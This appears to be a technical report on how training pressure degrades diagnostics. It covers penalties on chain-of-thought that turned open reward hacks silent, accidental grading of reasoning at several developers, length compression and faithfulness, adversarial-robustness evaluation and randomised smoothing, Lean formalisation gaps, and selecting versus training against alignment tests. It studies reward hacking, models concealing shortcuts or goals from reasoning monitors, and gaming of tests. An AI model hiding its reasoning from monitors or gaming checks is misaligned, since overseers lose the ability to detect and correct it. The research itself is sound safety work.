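Google has since published figures from a run in which such pressure arose by mistake. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached a model's written reasoning. The numbers come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small, and no production model came out of it. Between the start and the end of training:

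- hacking-related wording became 61 per cent less frequent;
- features of solutions that are associated with reward hacking became 26 per cent more frequent;
- the share of reward hacks that the model carried out silently, without mentioning them, rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

The 61 per cent figure measures a fall in words, not in openly discussed hacks, and the two readings imply very different totals. Suppose the model began with 100 hacks, 11.2 of them silent and 88.8 open. If open hacks had fallen by 61 per cent, 34.6 would be left. Since these would be 63.6 per cent of the final total, that total would be about 54, and hacking would have almost halved. If the number of hacks instead rose by 26 per cent, as the solution features did, the final total would be 126, with 46 silent and 80 open. Open hacks would then have fallen by only 10 per cent, while silent ones would have quadrupled.

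The larger total is more plausible because it is based on what the model did rather than what it wrote about it. It is still an estimate, since a solution can have suspicious features without being a hack. The rise in silent hacking is more certain. Silent hacks went from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent of all hacks, so their number must have risen unless the total number of hacks fell by more than 69 per cent.

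A monitor that reads only the reasoning could have caught at most 88.8 per cent of the hacks at the start and 63.6 per cent at the end. Anyone who judged the penalty by the wording alone would have thought it was working well.

Google also looked at a comparable run with the reasoning removed from view, and the hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change in wording, but weaker evidence that it caused the 26 per cent rise, because models often learn more hacks during reinforcement learning anyway.

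### When pressure on reasoning conflicts with the task

A penalty on reasoning doesn't always have this effect. *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict* (Kaufmann et al., 2026) names three possible relations between a reward for reasoning and a reward for outputs. The two rewards conflict if the highest-scoring outputs depend on reasoning that the reasoning reward penalises. They are orthogonal if the model can satisfy one without affecting the other, as with a rule that it must reason in English. They are aligned if high-scoring reasoning also leads to high-scoring outputs, as when a model does better at mathematics by writing down each step. One would expect harm mainly when the rewards conflict.

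The Google run looks like a conflict, because the hacks presumably still earned reward while talk of them cost some. The KL-regularised objective from the first section gives a rough idea of what to expect. Let $c$ be the reasoning, $y$ the output, $r(y)$ the reward for the output, and $\lambda$ a penalty that applies whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut, with $m(c)=1$ if it does and 0 if not. Full optimisation turns the original model $\pi_0$ into

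$$\pi^*(c,y)\propto\pi_0(c,y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)-\lambda\,m(c)}{\beta}\right).$$

Among shortcuts that earn the same reward, $r(y)$ cancels, so the odds that a shortcut is silent rise by a factor of $e^{\lambda/\beta}$. In the Google run these odds rose about 4.5-fold. Under this formula, a penalty $\lambda$ of about $1.5\beta$ would produce that increase.

Suppose the original model takes a shortcut in 40 per cent of its answers, 11.2 per cent of them silently, and that a shortcut earns $\beta$ more than an honest answer. The table shows the result of full optimisation, as percentages of all answers.

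| Penalty $\lambda$ | Open shortcuts | Silent shortcuts | All shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57 | 7 | 64 |
| $1.5\beta$ | 23 | 13 | 36 |
| $5\beta$ | 1 | 17 | 18 |

The penalty reduces cheating here from 64 to 18 per cent of answers. But silent cheating more than doubles, and a monitor that reads the reasoning would find almost no cheating. The outcome also depends on the strength of the training pressure. If $\beta$ were a third as large and the rewards stayed the same, silent cheating would make up about 60 per cent of answers even with the largest penalty in the table.

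Making the shortcut less rewarding helps more directly. With a penalty of $1.5\beta$ and no extra reward for shortcuts, silent shortcuts would make up 6 per cent of answers instead of 13. Similarly, easier problems reduced cheating in the programming experiments, even without a detector. The calculation assumes that silent shortcuts work as well as open ones. If a shortcut is so complicated that the model has to plan it in writing, hiding the plan would make the shortcut less likely to succeed and the penalty more effective.

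### Rewards that score only the output

Keeping graders away from the reasoning doesn't isolate it from training. The model produces reasoning and output as one sequence, whose log-probability is

$$\log\pi(c,y\mid x)=\log\pi(c\mid x)+\log\pi(y\mid c,x)$$

for a prompt $x$. When an output scores well, reinforcement learning makes the whole sequence more likely, including the reasoning. If a grader dislikes outputs that admit to a shortcut, and admissions in the output usually follow admissions in the reasoning, training will make both rarer. The same weights also produce both kinds of text, so a habit learned in one can spread to the other. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mentions that researchers have observed this spillover, and considers it plausible that it matters more than small amounts of accidental grading.

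In the idealised formula, setting $\lambda$ to zero gives $\pi^*(c\mid y)=\pi_0(c\mid y)$, so each output keeps the mix of reasoning it had in the original model, and spillover does not change how often that reasoning is honest. Training can still favour outputs that the original model reasoned about less openly. Real training also stops well before the optimum, so the mix for a given output may change too.

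Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, ran a small experiment whose result was contrary to what the formula suggests. They gave open models programming tasks with known vulnerabilities and told the models not to exploit them. The models learned to exploit the vulnerabilities anyway. Their reasoning matched their later actions in the run without a KL penalty, but not in the run with one.

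A possible explanation is that the original model, after reading the instruction, wrote reasoning about solving the task properly. The KL penalty then discouraged changes to that reasoning while the reward favoured different code. This would be an awkward side effect, since Cundy and Gleave found that a strong KL penalty protected honesty when a lie detector was mediocre. But with only two runs to compare, something other than the penalty might have caused the difference.

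### Shorter reasoning

Long reasoning is expensive, so developers have a commercial reason to shorten it. This is a form of pressure on reasoning that doesn't target any particular content. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested three ways of applying it to Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B, all with mathematics problems:

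- ThinkPrune cuts every response off at a fixed length before scoring it, so responses that are already short feel no pressure.
- L1 puts a target length in the prompt and penalises any deviation from it. The researchers tested each L1 model with budgets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens.
- A group penalty rewards correct responses for being shorter than the model's other responses to the same problem.

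They then measured two properties that people often treat as one. Monitorability is whether someone who reads the reasoning can tell that something in the prompt, such as a user's opinion, changed the answer. Faithfulness is how well the reasoning predicts the model's answers to related questions. For faithfulness, other language models saw an answer, with or without its reasoning, and predicted what the original model would say in a similar case. If $a_{\text{no}}$ and $a_{\text{cot}}$ are their accuracies without and with the reasoning, the score is

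$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{a_{\text{cot}}-a_{\text{no}}}{1-a_{\text{no}}}.$$

If the reasoning raises accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent, it provides 10 of the 30 points still available, so the score is 33 per cent.

Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations of model, method and budget. L1 shortened Olmo3-7B's reasoning by about 70 per cent and lowered its faithfulness score from 38.4 to 21 per cent. But the group penalty shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65 per cent and raised its score from 29.8 to 33.1 per cent, so short reasoning can be as informative as long reasoning.

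Most of the loss came from the model's answers becoming less consistent, which limits how well any predictor can do. In the example above, if the model gives its most common answer 90 per cent of the time, the best possible score is 20/30, or 67 per cent. If consistency falls to 85 per cent, the best possible score falls to 50 per cent. Across the 15 combinations, the change in faithfulness correlated at 0.87 with the change in consistency but only at 0.46 with the change in length.

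On a dataset of diabetes patients, the original Olmo3-7B relied almost entirely on glucose levels, and glucose appeared in its reasoning as the deciding factor. After L1 training with the 1,000-token budget, it predicted diabetes in only about half of its samples for patients with prediabetic glucose, and in a quarter for patients with normal levels. Prediabetic glucose still appeared in its reasoning as the main risk factor. Consistency fell from 99.4 to 83.5 per cent, and faithfulness from 76.7 to 11.8 per cent. Someone reading a single explanation would probably not have noticed the problem, so the test has to compare explanations with the model's behaviour on other patients.

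Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that shortening models' reasoning mostly preserved monitorability. They tested this with hints about what a user wanted to hear, and with medical questions that included misleading remarks about colleagues' opinions or common diagnoses. Models with shortened reasoning acknowledged these influences about as often as the originals, except after very heavy compression. An acknowledgement may need only one sentence, so a moderate limit leaves room for it and the pressure is close to orthogonal. As the limit tightens, the model has less room for both that sentence and the steps needed to solve the problem. The loss of monitorability depended on how much a model's reasoning had shrunk from its original length, so a length limit that is safe for one model may be too tight for another.

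### Training reasoning to be more informative

Developers could also train reasoning in the opposite direction, to tell a monitor more. *Monitorability Is Trainable* does this by rewarding the conditional mutual information between reasoning and output,

$$I(C;Y\mid X)=H(Y\mid X)-H(Y\mid X,C),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The difference is how much reading the reasoning $C$ reduces uncertainty about the output $Y$ once the prompt $X$ is known. The method concentrates on the least informative reasoning. It substantially restored monitorability in models that the researchers had deliberately degraded, some by compression and others by direct pressure from a monitor. Applied to undegraded models, it helped monitors predict safety-related behaviour on three benchmarks.

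A model can also easily raise the mutual information between its reasoning and its answer without disclosing what influenced the answer. If four answers are equally likely, the reasoning can provide at most 2 bits of information about which one the model will give. Reasoning that only states the answer provides both bits, even if a user's hint determined the answer and the reasoning never mentions the hint. The gains on the safety benchmarks are therefore better evidence than the rise in mutual information. Probes also became better at predicting the model's behaviour, which is useful because they use evidence other than the text. The most useful further test would be whether the trained models disclose influences like those in the medical questions.

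### Developers' rules and known breaches

The three largest US developers have all had accidents involving reasoning and rewards. Dragan and Popa present the shortcut penalty as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI has also tried to keep graders from having access to reasoning during training, and built a system that automatically detects when they do. Using the system to scan earlier training runs, OpenAI found that some graders had been given the reasoning of models it had already released. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of the training episodes.

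Graders saw the models' reasoning in 8 per cent of the reinforcement learning episodes for Anthropic's Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the safety research organisation Redwood Research, criticises the lapses but adds that the company relied little on monitorability in its risk report and had not made preserving it a top priority. Redwood thinks Anthropic takes more care with the measures its safety case depends on.

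These percentages measure how often a grader could see the reasoning, not how much pressure it applied. A grader that can see the reasoning in 8 per cent of episodes but ignores it does no direct harm, while one that penalises every mention of a shortcut could do a lot of harm even if it sees the reasoning in only 1.5 per cent.

OpenAI investigated its breach and concluded that the effect was probably not substantial. Letting the graders see the reasoning made no easily measurable difference to their rewards, and the models' scores on monitorability tests stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on its score, but did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. It then ran further experiments, nearly all of which applied the pressure to more samples than any released model had received. The pressure did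 not change properties such as how confident the reasoning sounded.

Redwood Research reviewed this evidence and mostly agreed, saying it removed about 80 per cent of the concern the breach would otherwise have raised. Redwood still worries about effects too small for these tests to detect. Two graders with slightly different instructions might disagree 3 per cent of the time even if neither sees the reasoning, so a 1 per cent effect from seeing it could easily go unnoticed. Redwood guesses that training might have involved ten trillion tokens, in which case 1 per cent of the affected 1.5 per cent would be 1.5 billion tokens.

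The review describes a hypothetical model that mentions wanting power in 0.1 per cent of the affected episodes, and a grader that lowers the reward only in those cases. The grader would lower the reward in about 15 of every million training episodes. (The review gives the figure as 150, but 0.1 per cent of 1.5 per cent is 15 in a million.) The model might learn to stop mentioning such goals while its reasoning stayed informative about everything the monitorability tests cover.

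Redwood Research estimates a roughly 3 per cent chance that the training led the models to suppress something of this kind. The formula for sampled answers in the first section supports a low estimate, because training pushes very weakly on text the model rarely produces. If the training did cause suppression, a model's reasoning would probably still reveal a harmful action while the model was planning it. But developers would have lost an early warning that the model had bad goals, and later models trained on its outputs could inherit the problem.

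### Losses without a penalty

Reasoning can also become less informative when no grader has ever seen it. The system card for OpenAI's Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that the model's reasoning contains less evidence of its misbehaviour than that of earlier models. OpenAI had already listed changes in training data and continued scaling among the things that might weaken monitorability. A more capable model can do more of a task without written reasoning, so it may leave out a shortcut that an earlier model would have had to work out in writing. Some models are also better than others at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro still scores higher on this ability than all current models, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the benchmark did not yet exist.

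Comparing Astra with its predecessors can't separate these causes, because pretraining, data and reinforcement learning all change between models. Google's comparison and OpenAI's repeated run come closer, since each compares similar training with and without a grader that sees the reasoning. To isolate the effect of pretraining, developers would need to apply the same reinforcement learning to base models of different strengths, keep the reasoning out of every reward, and test how often each model's reasoning reveals the same kinds of misbehaviour. If the reasoning of stronger base models revealed misbehaviour less often, hiding the reasoning from graders would not be enough to preserve it as evidence.

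## Robustness measured by attacks and robustness proved by bounds

None of the diagnostics so far came with a proof that the model had the property it measured. Image classifiers are a useful comparison because researchers have studied their robustness both by attacking the models and by proving bounds.

A classifier is robust at an image if no small change to the image makes the classifier mislabel it. A change is commonly defined as small if no pixel value moves by more than $\epsilon=8/255$, or 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness, which people barely notice. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every allowed change.

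Nobody can try every change to an image, since even the tiny photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard test set, have 3,072 pixel values each. Researchers run an attack, a program that searches for a change that makes the classifier wrong. If the search succeeds, the altered image proves that the classifier isn't robust there, because anyone can check that the change is within the limit and the label is wrong. If the search fails, either the classifier is robust there or the search was poor. Accuracy under an attack is therefore only a diagnostic, which can be much higher than the true robust accuracy but never lower.

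### Training against a weak attack

The simplest attack takes one step. It computes the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to the image $x$, then moves every pixel value by the full allowance in the direction that raises the loss:

$$\delta=\epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\bigr),$$

where $f$ is the classifier and $y$ the true label. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is stronger. It takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient each time, and pulls the image back whenever it leaves the allowed range. In adversarial training, developers run an attack on each batch of images and train the classifier to label the altered versions correctly, which turns accuracy under that attack into the training target.

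One-step attacks take little compute, so early work often used them. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a large network on CIFAR-10 in three ways. The table gives the network's accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Unaltered images | One-step attack | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 32.7 | 3.5 |
| Against the one-step attack | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 |
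| Against PGD | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 |

Even without the last column, the middle row shows a problem, because the network scores 95.1 per cent under attack and only 90.3 per cent without it. Accuracy under the worst allowed change can't exceed accuracy on unaltered images, since an attacker can leave an image alone. This attack is therefore helping the network classify images. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) had found the same thing on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, with about 87 per cent under attack against 77 per cent without. The paper calls this label leaking. The attack uses the true label to choose the direction of the change, so the altered image contains information about the label that the network can learn to use.

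### Gradient masking

A gradient describes the loss only close to an image. A network can defeat a gradient-based attack by keeping the loss low across the whole allowed range, which is robustness, or by distorting the loss near the image until the gradient no longer points towards the harmful changes. The second is called gradient masking. The harmful changes still exist, but the attack doesn't find them. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) gives gradient masking as the reason that training against the one-step attack fails.

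Developers have also built masking into their classifiers, often without meaning to. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly.

One of the seven defences, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually doesn't change the row, so an attacker can't use the gradient to find a change that flips the label, although a slightly larger change can still flip it. To attack this defence, Athalye and colleagues ran the encoding normally but substituted a smooth approximation when they computed the gradient. Against defences that alter the image at random, they averaged the gradient over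 many random draws.

| Defence | Accuracy under the designers' attack (%) | Under the new attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 80 | 30 |
| Cleaning the image with a generative model, CIFAR-10 | 46 | 9 |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | 33 | 0 |
| Cropping, compression and similar changes, ImageNet | over 60 | 0 |
| Adversarial training with PGD, CIFAR-10 | 46 | 47 |

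The first row most resembles the other cases in this report, because the designers trained the network against their own attack on the encoding. That attack was weak, and the network was less robust than one with ordinary adversarial training and no encoding, which kept close to 50 per cent accuracy.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of masking. For example, a one-step attack beats one with many steps, or an attack with no limit on the size of the change sometimes fails. They cautioned that the list might miss some cases, but researchers began to treat the absence of all five signs as sufficient evidence that a defence was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) describes this practice and concludes that the list can't support a conclusive test.

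### Catastrophic overfitting

Training against the one-step attack doesn't always fail. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that it works if each attack starts from a random point within the allowed range instead of from the original image. Their results on CIFAR-10, in per cent, were:

| One-step training | Unaltered images | PGD, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No random start | 85.2 | 0.0 |
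| No random start, stopped early | 71.1 | 38.9 |
| Random start, step of 8/255 | 85.3 | 44.0 |
| Random start, step of 10/255 | 83.8 | 46.1 |
| Random start, step of 16/255 | 86.1 | 0.0 |

In the runs that ended at zero, the network first became reasonably robust and then lost all its robustness within a couple of passes through the data. Wong, Rice and Kolter call this catastrophic overfitting. They explain that the network overfits to the attack because the attack produces too little variety. Without a random start, the attack moves each pixel value by exactly $\epsilon$ up or down, or not at all, and the network becomes robust only to changes of those sizes. When they ran PGD on a collapsed network, it found harmful changes of intermediate sizes. A random start supplies these intermediate sizes, but a step of 16/255 removes them because it is twice $\epsilon$ and carries every pixel value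 to the edge of the allowed range, wherever it began.

Testing on new images with the same one-step attack does not reveal the collapse. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a run in which accuracy under PGD dropped around the thirteenth pass through the data, while accuracy under the one-step attack jumped on both the training and test images. A held-out diagnostic for this collapse therefore needs a different attack as well as different images. The second attack can take little compute. Wong, Rice and Kolter ran five steps of PGD on a single batch after each pass, which was enough for them to notice the collapse and stop training with most of the robustness intact.

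With the random start, 12 minutes of training on this weak target gave nearly the same robustness as the 45.8 per cent Madry and colleagues reached. PGD training with the same speed-ups took 69 minutes and reached 50.7 per cent. Wong, Rice and Kolter also checked the result without an attack, using an exact method that covers every allowed change, for small networks that read handwritten digits. They proved a network with one-step training robust on 96.8 per cent of images at $\epsilon=0.1$. The PGD attack had given 97.5 per cent, which in this case overstated robustness by less than one percentage point. The exact calculation was too slow for $\epsilon=0.3$ or for larger photographs.

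Catastrophic overfitting remains a practical concern. *SORA* (2026) proposes a new fast training method and still includes plain one-step training as a baseline when comparing how well methods avoid catastrophic overfitting.

### How researchers test robustness now

In 2019 Carlini and colleagues published a checklist for evaluations. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises it as advising evaluators to use several different attacks, design some of them for the particular defence, and confirm that each search has converged. AutoAttack, released in 2020, implements part of this advice. It runs four attacks, one of them gradient-free, with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that AutoAttack's designers re-tested more than 50 published models and often found accuracy more than 10 points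 below the reported figure. The public leaderboard RobustBench adopted AutoAttack, which *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes as the leaderboard's current standard tool.

Testing with several attacks still changes the results. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports the accuracy of ImageNet models from the leaderboard under 100 steps of PGD and under AutoAttack, with perturbations of up to 4/255. For eleven of them, accuracy was 2.3 to 6.0 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. The ranking also changed, with one model leading another by 48.4 to 46.0 per cent under PGD but trailing it by 42.4 to 43.1 per cent under AutoAttack.

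These gaps are much smaller than those of 2018, but AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks, so a new defence can mask gradients in a way those attacks don't handle. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) studied a defence that had held up against several state-of-the-art attacks. They cut its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62 to 11 per cent with attacks adapted to it. Their first version had overstated the damage because a bug let the attack make changes ten times larger than the limit. Such an error is easy to correct because anyone can measure the size of a change, but confirming that no harmful change exists requires a proof.

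### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, supply such a proof for a classifier of any size. They start from any base classifier $f$ and build a new one, $g$, which takes a vote. To label an image $x$, $g$ adds random noise to it many times and returns the label that $f$ gives most often:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\mathbb P\bigl(f(x+\eta)=c\bigr),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

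The noise is normally distributed, with standard deviation $\sigma$ for each pixel value. If $f$ gives the most common label with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$, then $g$ returns the same label for every image within a distance of

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\bigr).$$

Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, which range from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). The function $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is 2.33 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is −2.33. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.99$ and $p_B=0.01$, the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

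The proof compares two clouds of noisy images. One surrounds the original image and the other surrounds the attacker's version, at a distance of $\|\delta\|$. If the distance is small relative to $\sigma$, the clouds overlap heavily, and $f$ must give an image in the overlap the same label whichever cloud it came from. The worst possible $f$ concentrates its mistakes on the side towards which the attacker moves, beyond a flat boundary. Even for that classifier, the probability of the original label after the attack is

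$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right).$$

In the example, this falls from 91 per cent at a distance of 0.5 to 63 per cent at 1.0 and 50 per cent at 1.16, where the label could lose the vote.

The radius is a certificate because the bound holds for any $f$, however it was trained. It would hold even if developers had masked the gradients of $f$ or trained it specifically to get a large radius. The only way to enlarge the radius at a given noise level is to make $f$ label the noisy copies more consistently, and the theorem proves that this consistency gives robustness.

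A real network's $p_A$ has to be estimated by sampling, which adds a small chance of error. Cohen and colleagues have the network label 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the most common label, then 100,000 more to find a lower limit for $p_A$, and they use one minus that limit as $p_B$. The chance of certifying a radius that is too large is at most 0.1 per cent. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get the same label, the certified radius is about 1.14 instead of 1.16, and with 990 of 1,000 it is about 0.99. The 0.1 per cent applies to a single run, so a developer who repeated the procedure and kept the largest radius would be more likely to certify one that is too large.

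The theorem also assumes the same $\sigma$ for every image. Some later methods adjusted the noise to each image but kept the original formula. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) gives a counterexample in which the resulting radius is wrong.

### What a larger radius can cost

More noise allows larger certified radii but makes images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier with $\sigma=0.25$ labelled 67 per cent of images correctly, and Cohen and colleagues certified 49 per cent as both correct and robust within a radius of 0.5. With $\sigma=1$, they certified 12 per cent at a radius of 3, but accuracy fell to 44 per cent.

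Training to increase the average certified radius can have a similar drawback. This average, which counts a wrongly labelled image as zero, became a common way to rank training methods. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) shows that it heavily favours easy images. With $\sigma=1$, raising $p_A$ from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.7 to an image's radius, as much as raising $p_A$ from zero to 0.76.

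A classifier that always gives the same answer can have a larger average certified radius than one that is always correct. Because its label never changes, it gets the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify, about 3.8. If half the test images have that label and the rest count as zero, its average is 1.9. A classifier that labels every image correctly, with $p_A=0.9$ each time, averages less than 1.3. The constant classifier's certificates are all true, because a certificate guarantees only that the label stays the same within the radius.

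Sun and colleagues tested whether easy images could explain published progress. They dropped hard images, those with a low $p_A$, partway through training, showed the network easy images more often, and searched for noise that still caused mistakes. The table compares the result on CIFAR-10 with $\sigma=0.5$ to training on plain noise and to MACER, a method that directly maximises certified radii.

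| Training | Average radius | Correct (%) | Correct and certified at 0.5 (%) | At 1.0 (%) | At 1.75 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise | 0.562 | 68.7 | 45.7 | 23.7 | 4.8 |
| MACER | 0.680 | 64.7 | 49.5 | 34.0 | 12.0 |
| Easy images favoured | 0.760 | 59.3 | 49.6 | 38.9 | 23.0 |

The improvements at larger radii are real, unlike the apparent robustness of the networks that scored 95 per cent under one attack and zero under another. However, accuracy in the third column fell by more than 9 points while the average radius rose by a third. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend reporting accuracy at every radius, or the whole distribution of $p_A$, instead of one average.

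A certificate also covers only the kind of change it specifies. An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 pixel values. A change with a total distance of 1.16, spread evenly, moves each value by only three quarters of a brightness step. The ImageNet attacks above could move every value by four steps, a total distance of about 6. Rotating a photograph or changing the lighting also usually moves it further than the certified radius, and people would want the label to stay the same. Attack-based training has the same limitation. *Auto-ART* mentions a benchmark that tested 16 models with nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths and found worst-case accuracy below random guessing.

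### Proof checkers and the intended theorem

Mathematical proofs raise the same question of what a certificate covers. Lean is a programming language for mathematics, and its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, whether a person wrote it or a model did to earn a reward for passing the checker. But someone first has to translate the intended theorem into a formal statement, and Lean doesn't check that the translation is faithful.

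Translating a problem into a formal statement can introduce ordinary mistakes. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) lists errors in a popular benchmark, such as a formal goal that covers only non-negative numbers when the original problem covers all real numbers. A proof of the narrower goal is valid but doesn't solve the original problem. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 formal statements, many of them open research problems, in which contributors have found and fixed 291 mistranslations. Reviewers check every contribution, and the project has AI provers try to prove or disprove the statements. When people inspect the provers' successes, they mainly find more mistranslations.

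This is partly a selection effect. Suppose 50 of 1,000 open problems have a faulty formal version, and a prover solves half of the faulty ones, which are often easy by accident, but only 1 per cent of the rest. It would solve 25 faulty problems and about 10 correctly formalised ones, so more than two thirds of its valid proofs would be for statements that differ from the intended problems.

Asking a model to review the translation helps, but it can miss errors. *AI4SLT* (2026) reports three false formal statements that survived several rounds of review by the model trying to prove them, until a person found counterexamples. The model could never complete a proof of these statements, which hinted at a problem, but there is no such hint when a mistranslation happens to be true. *AIProver* (2026) has its model compare the original and the translation clause by clause, in both directions, to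 catch both extra and missing assumptions.

Stating a theorem correctly in a formal language does not check its written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a true theorem, that $x^3-x^2-x+1$ is never negative when $x\ge-1$, with a proof that wrongly factored the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. (At $x=0$ the polynomial is 1 and this product is −1.) When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the chatbot found the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and returned a valid proof. A system that revises its translation until Lean accepts it will tend to repair or replace a faulty argument, so Lean's acceptance is poor evidence that the original proof was correct.

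Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. The translation of the main theorem is sound, since OpenAI took its formal statement from *Formal Conjectures* with only technical adjustments, but the intermediate steps differ. One lemma in the written paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the Lean version needs five, and another estimate has a different bound and proof. They don't say that the written proof is wrong. The Lean proof establishes the theorem, but a mathematician who wants to reuse the four-derivative lemma still has to check it by hand.

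## When a passed diagnostic should not count as a certificate

In March 2025, Matt MacDermott argued that choosing models with a test is very different from training them on it. In his example, a developer has a long list of ideas for training a model, and 10 per cent of them produce an aligned model, meaning one that pursues the goals its developers intended. The developer also has a test that 90 per cent of aligned models pass and 90 per cent of misaligned models fail. The essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) also discusses this example.

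### Choosing models that pass and training models to pass

If the developer tries ideas at random and discards every model that fails, the result follows from counting. Of 1,000 models, 100 are aligned, and 90 of these pass. The other 900 are misaligned, and 90 of these pass as well. Half of the passing models are therefore aligned, up from 10 per cent. With $A$ for aligned, $M$ for misaligned and $T$ for passing the test, Bayes' rule gives the same result as odds:

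$$\frac{P(A\mid T)}{P(M\mid T)}=\frac{P(T\mid A)}{P(T\mid M)}\cdot\frac{P(A)}{P(M)}=\frac{0.9}{0.1}\cdot\frac{0.1}{0.9}=1.$$

The first factor, $P(T\mid A)/P(T\mid M)$, is the likelihood ratio. It measures how strongly a pass favours alignment, and here it is 9.

Now suppose the developer adds a penalty for failing the test to the training loss. MacDermott assumes that the test is easy to circumvent: a small change to any failing model's weights would make it pass without changing whether it is aligned. Gradient training will probably find that change. All 1,000 models then pass and 100 of them are still aligned, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and a pass leaves the chance of alignment at 10 per cent.

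The 50 per cent follows from the assumptions, but the 10 per cent is partly a guess, as MacDermott says, because nobody can be sure what training with a changed loss will produce. If the penalty aligns a share $g$ of the misaligned models and every model passes, the aligned share is $0.1+0.9g$. Training beats selection when $g$ exceeds 4/9, or about 44 per cent. The lie-detector experiments suggest that either outcome is possible, since reinforcement learning produced mostly honest answers with a very good detector and mostly lies with a poor one.

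MacDermott also gives a harder case, in which only 1 per cent of models are aligned and an aligned model is just twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one. Passing the test then raises the odds of alignment from 1:99 to 2:99, a probability of about 2 per cent. Passing seven such tests with independent errors would raise the odds to 128:99, or 56 per cent. If the same misaligned models pass all seven tests, the last six add no evidence of alignment.

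### How repeated selection becomes training

MacDermott's 50 per cent figure holds only if each idea is new and independent. He acknowledges that developers use earlier scores to decide what to try next, and that they aim for the highest score rather than a bare pass. He still expects this to cause much less overfitting than gradient training.

But selection can make a pass nearly worthless as evidence even when no model is trained on the diagnostic. Suppose a developer makes 20 slight variants of one model and keeps any that passes. The variants probably share the same goals, but their results may differ by luck. If each variant of a misaligned model has an independent 10 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is $1-0.9^{20}$, or 88 per cent. An aligned model would almost certainly produce a pass too, so if the chance of alignment was 10 per cent beforehand, a pass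 raises it only to 11 per cent. Counting the passes would recover the lost information, because about 18 of the 20 variants would pass if the model were aligned and about two if it were misaligned.

Earlier failures also lower the chance that a model that passes is aligned, because ideas from one research field tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose two cases are equally likely: either 20 per cent of the ideas work, or none do. The average is still 10 per cent, and if the first model passes, its chance of being aligned is still 50 per cent. But if ten models fail and the eleventh passes, its chance is only about 19 per cent, because the failures make it more likely that none of the ideas work.

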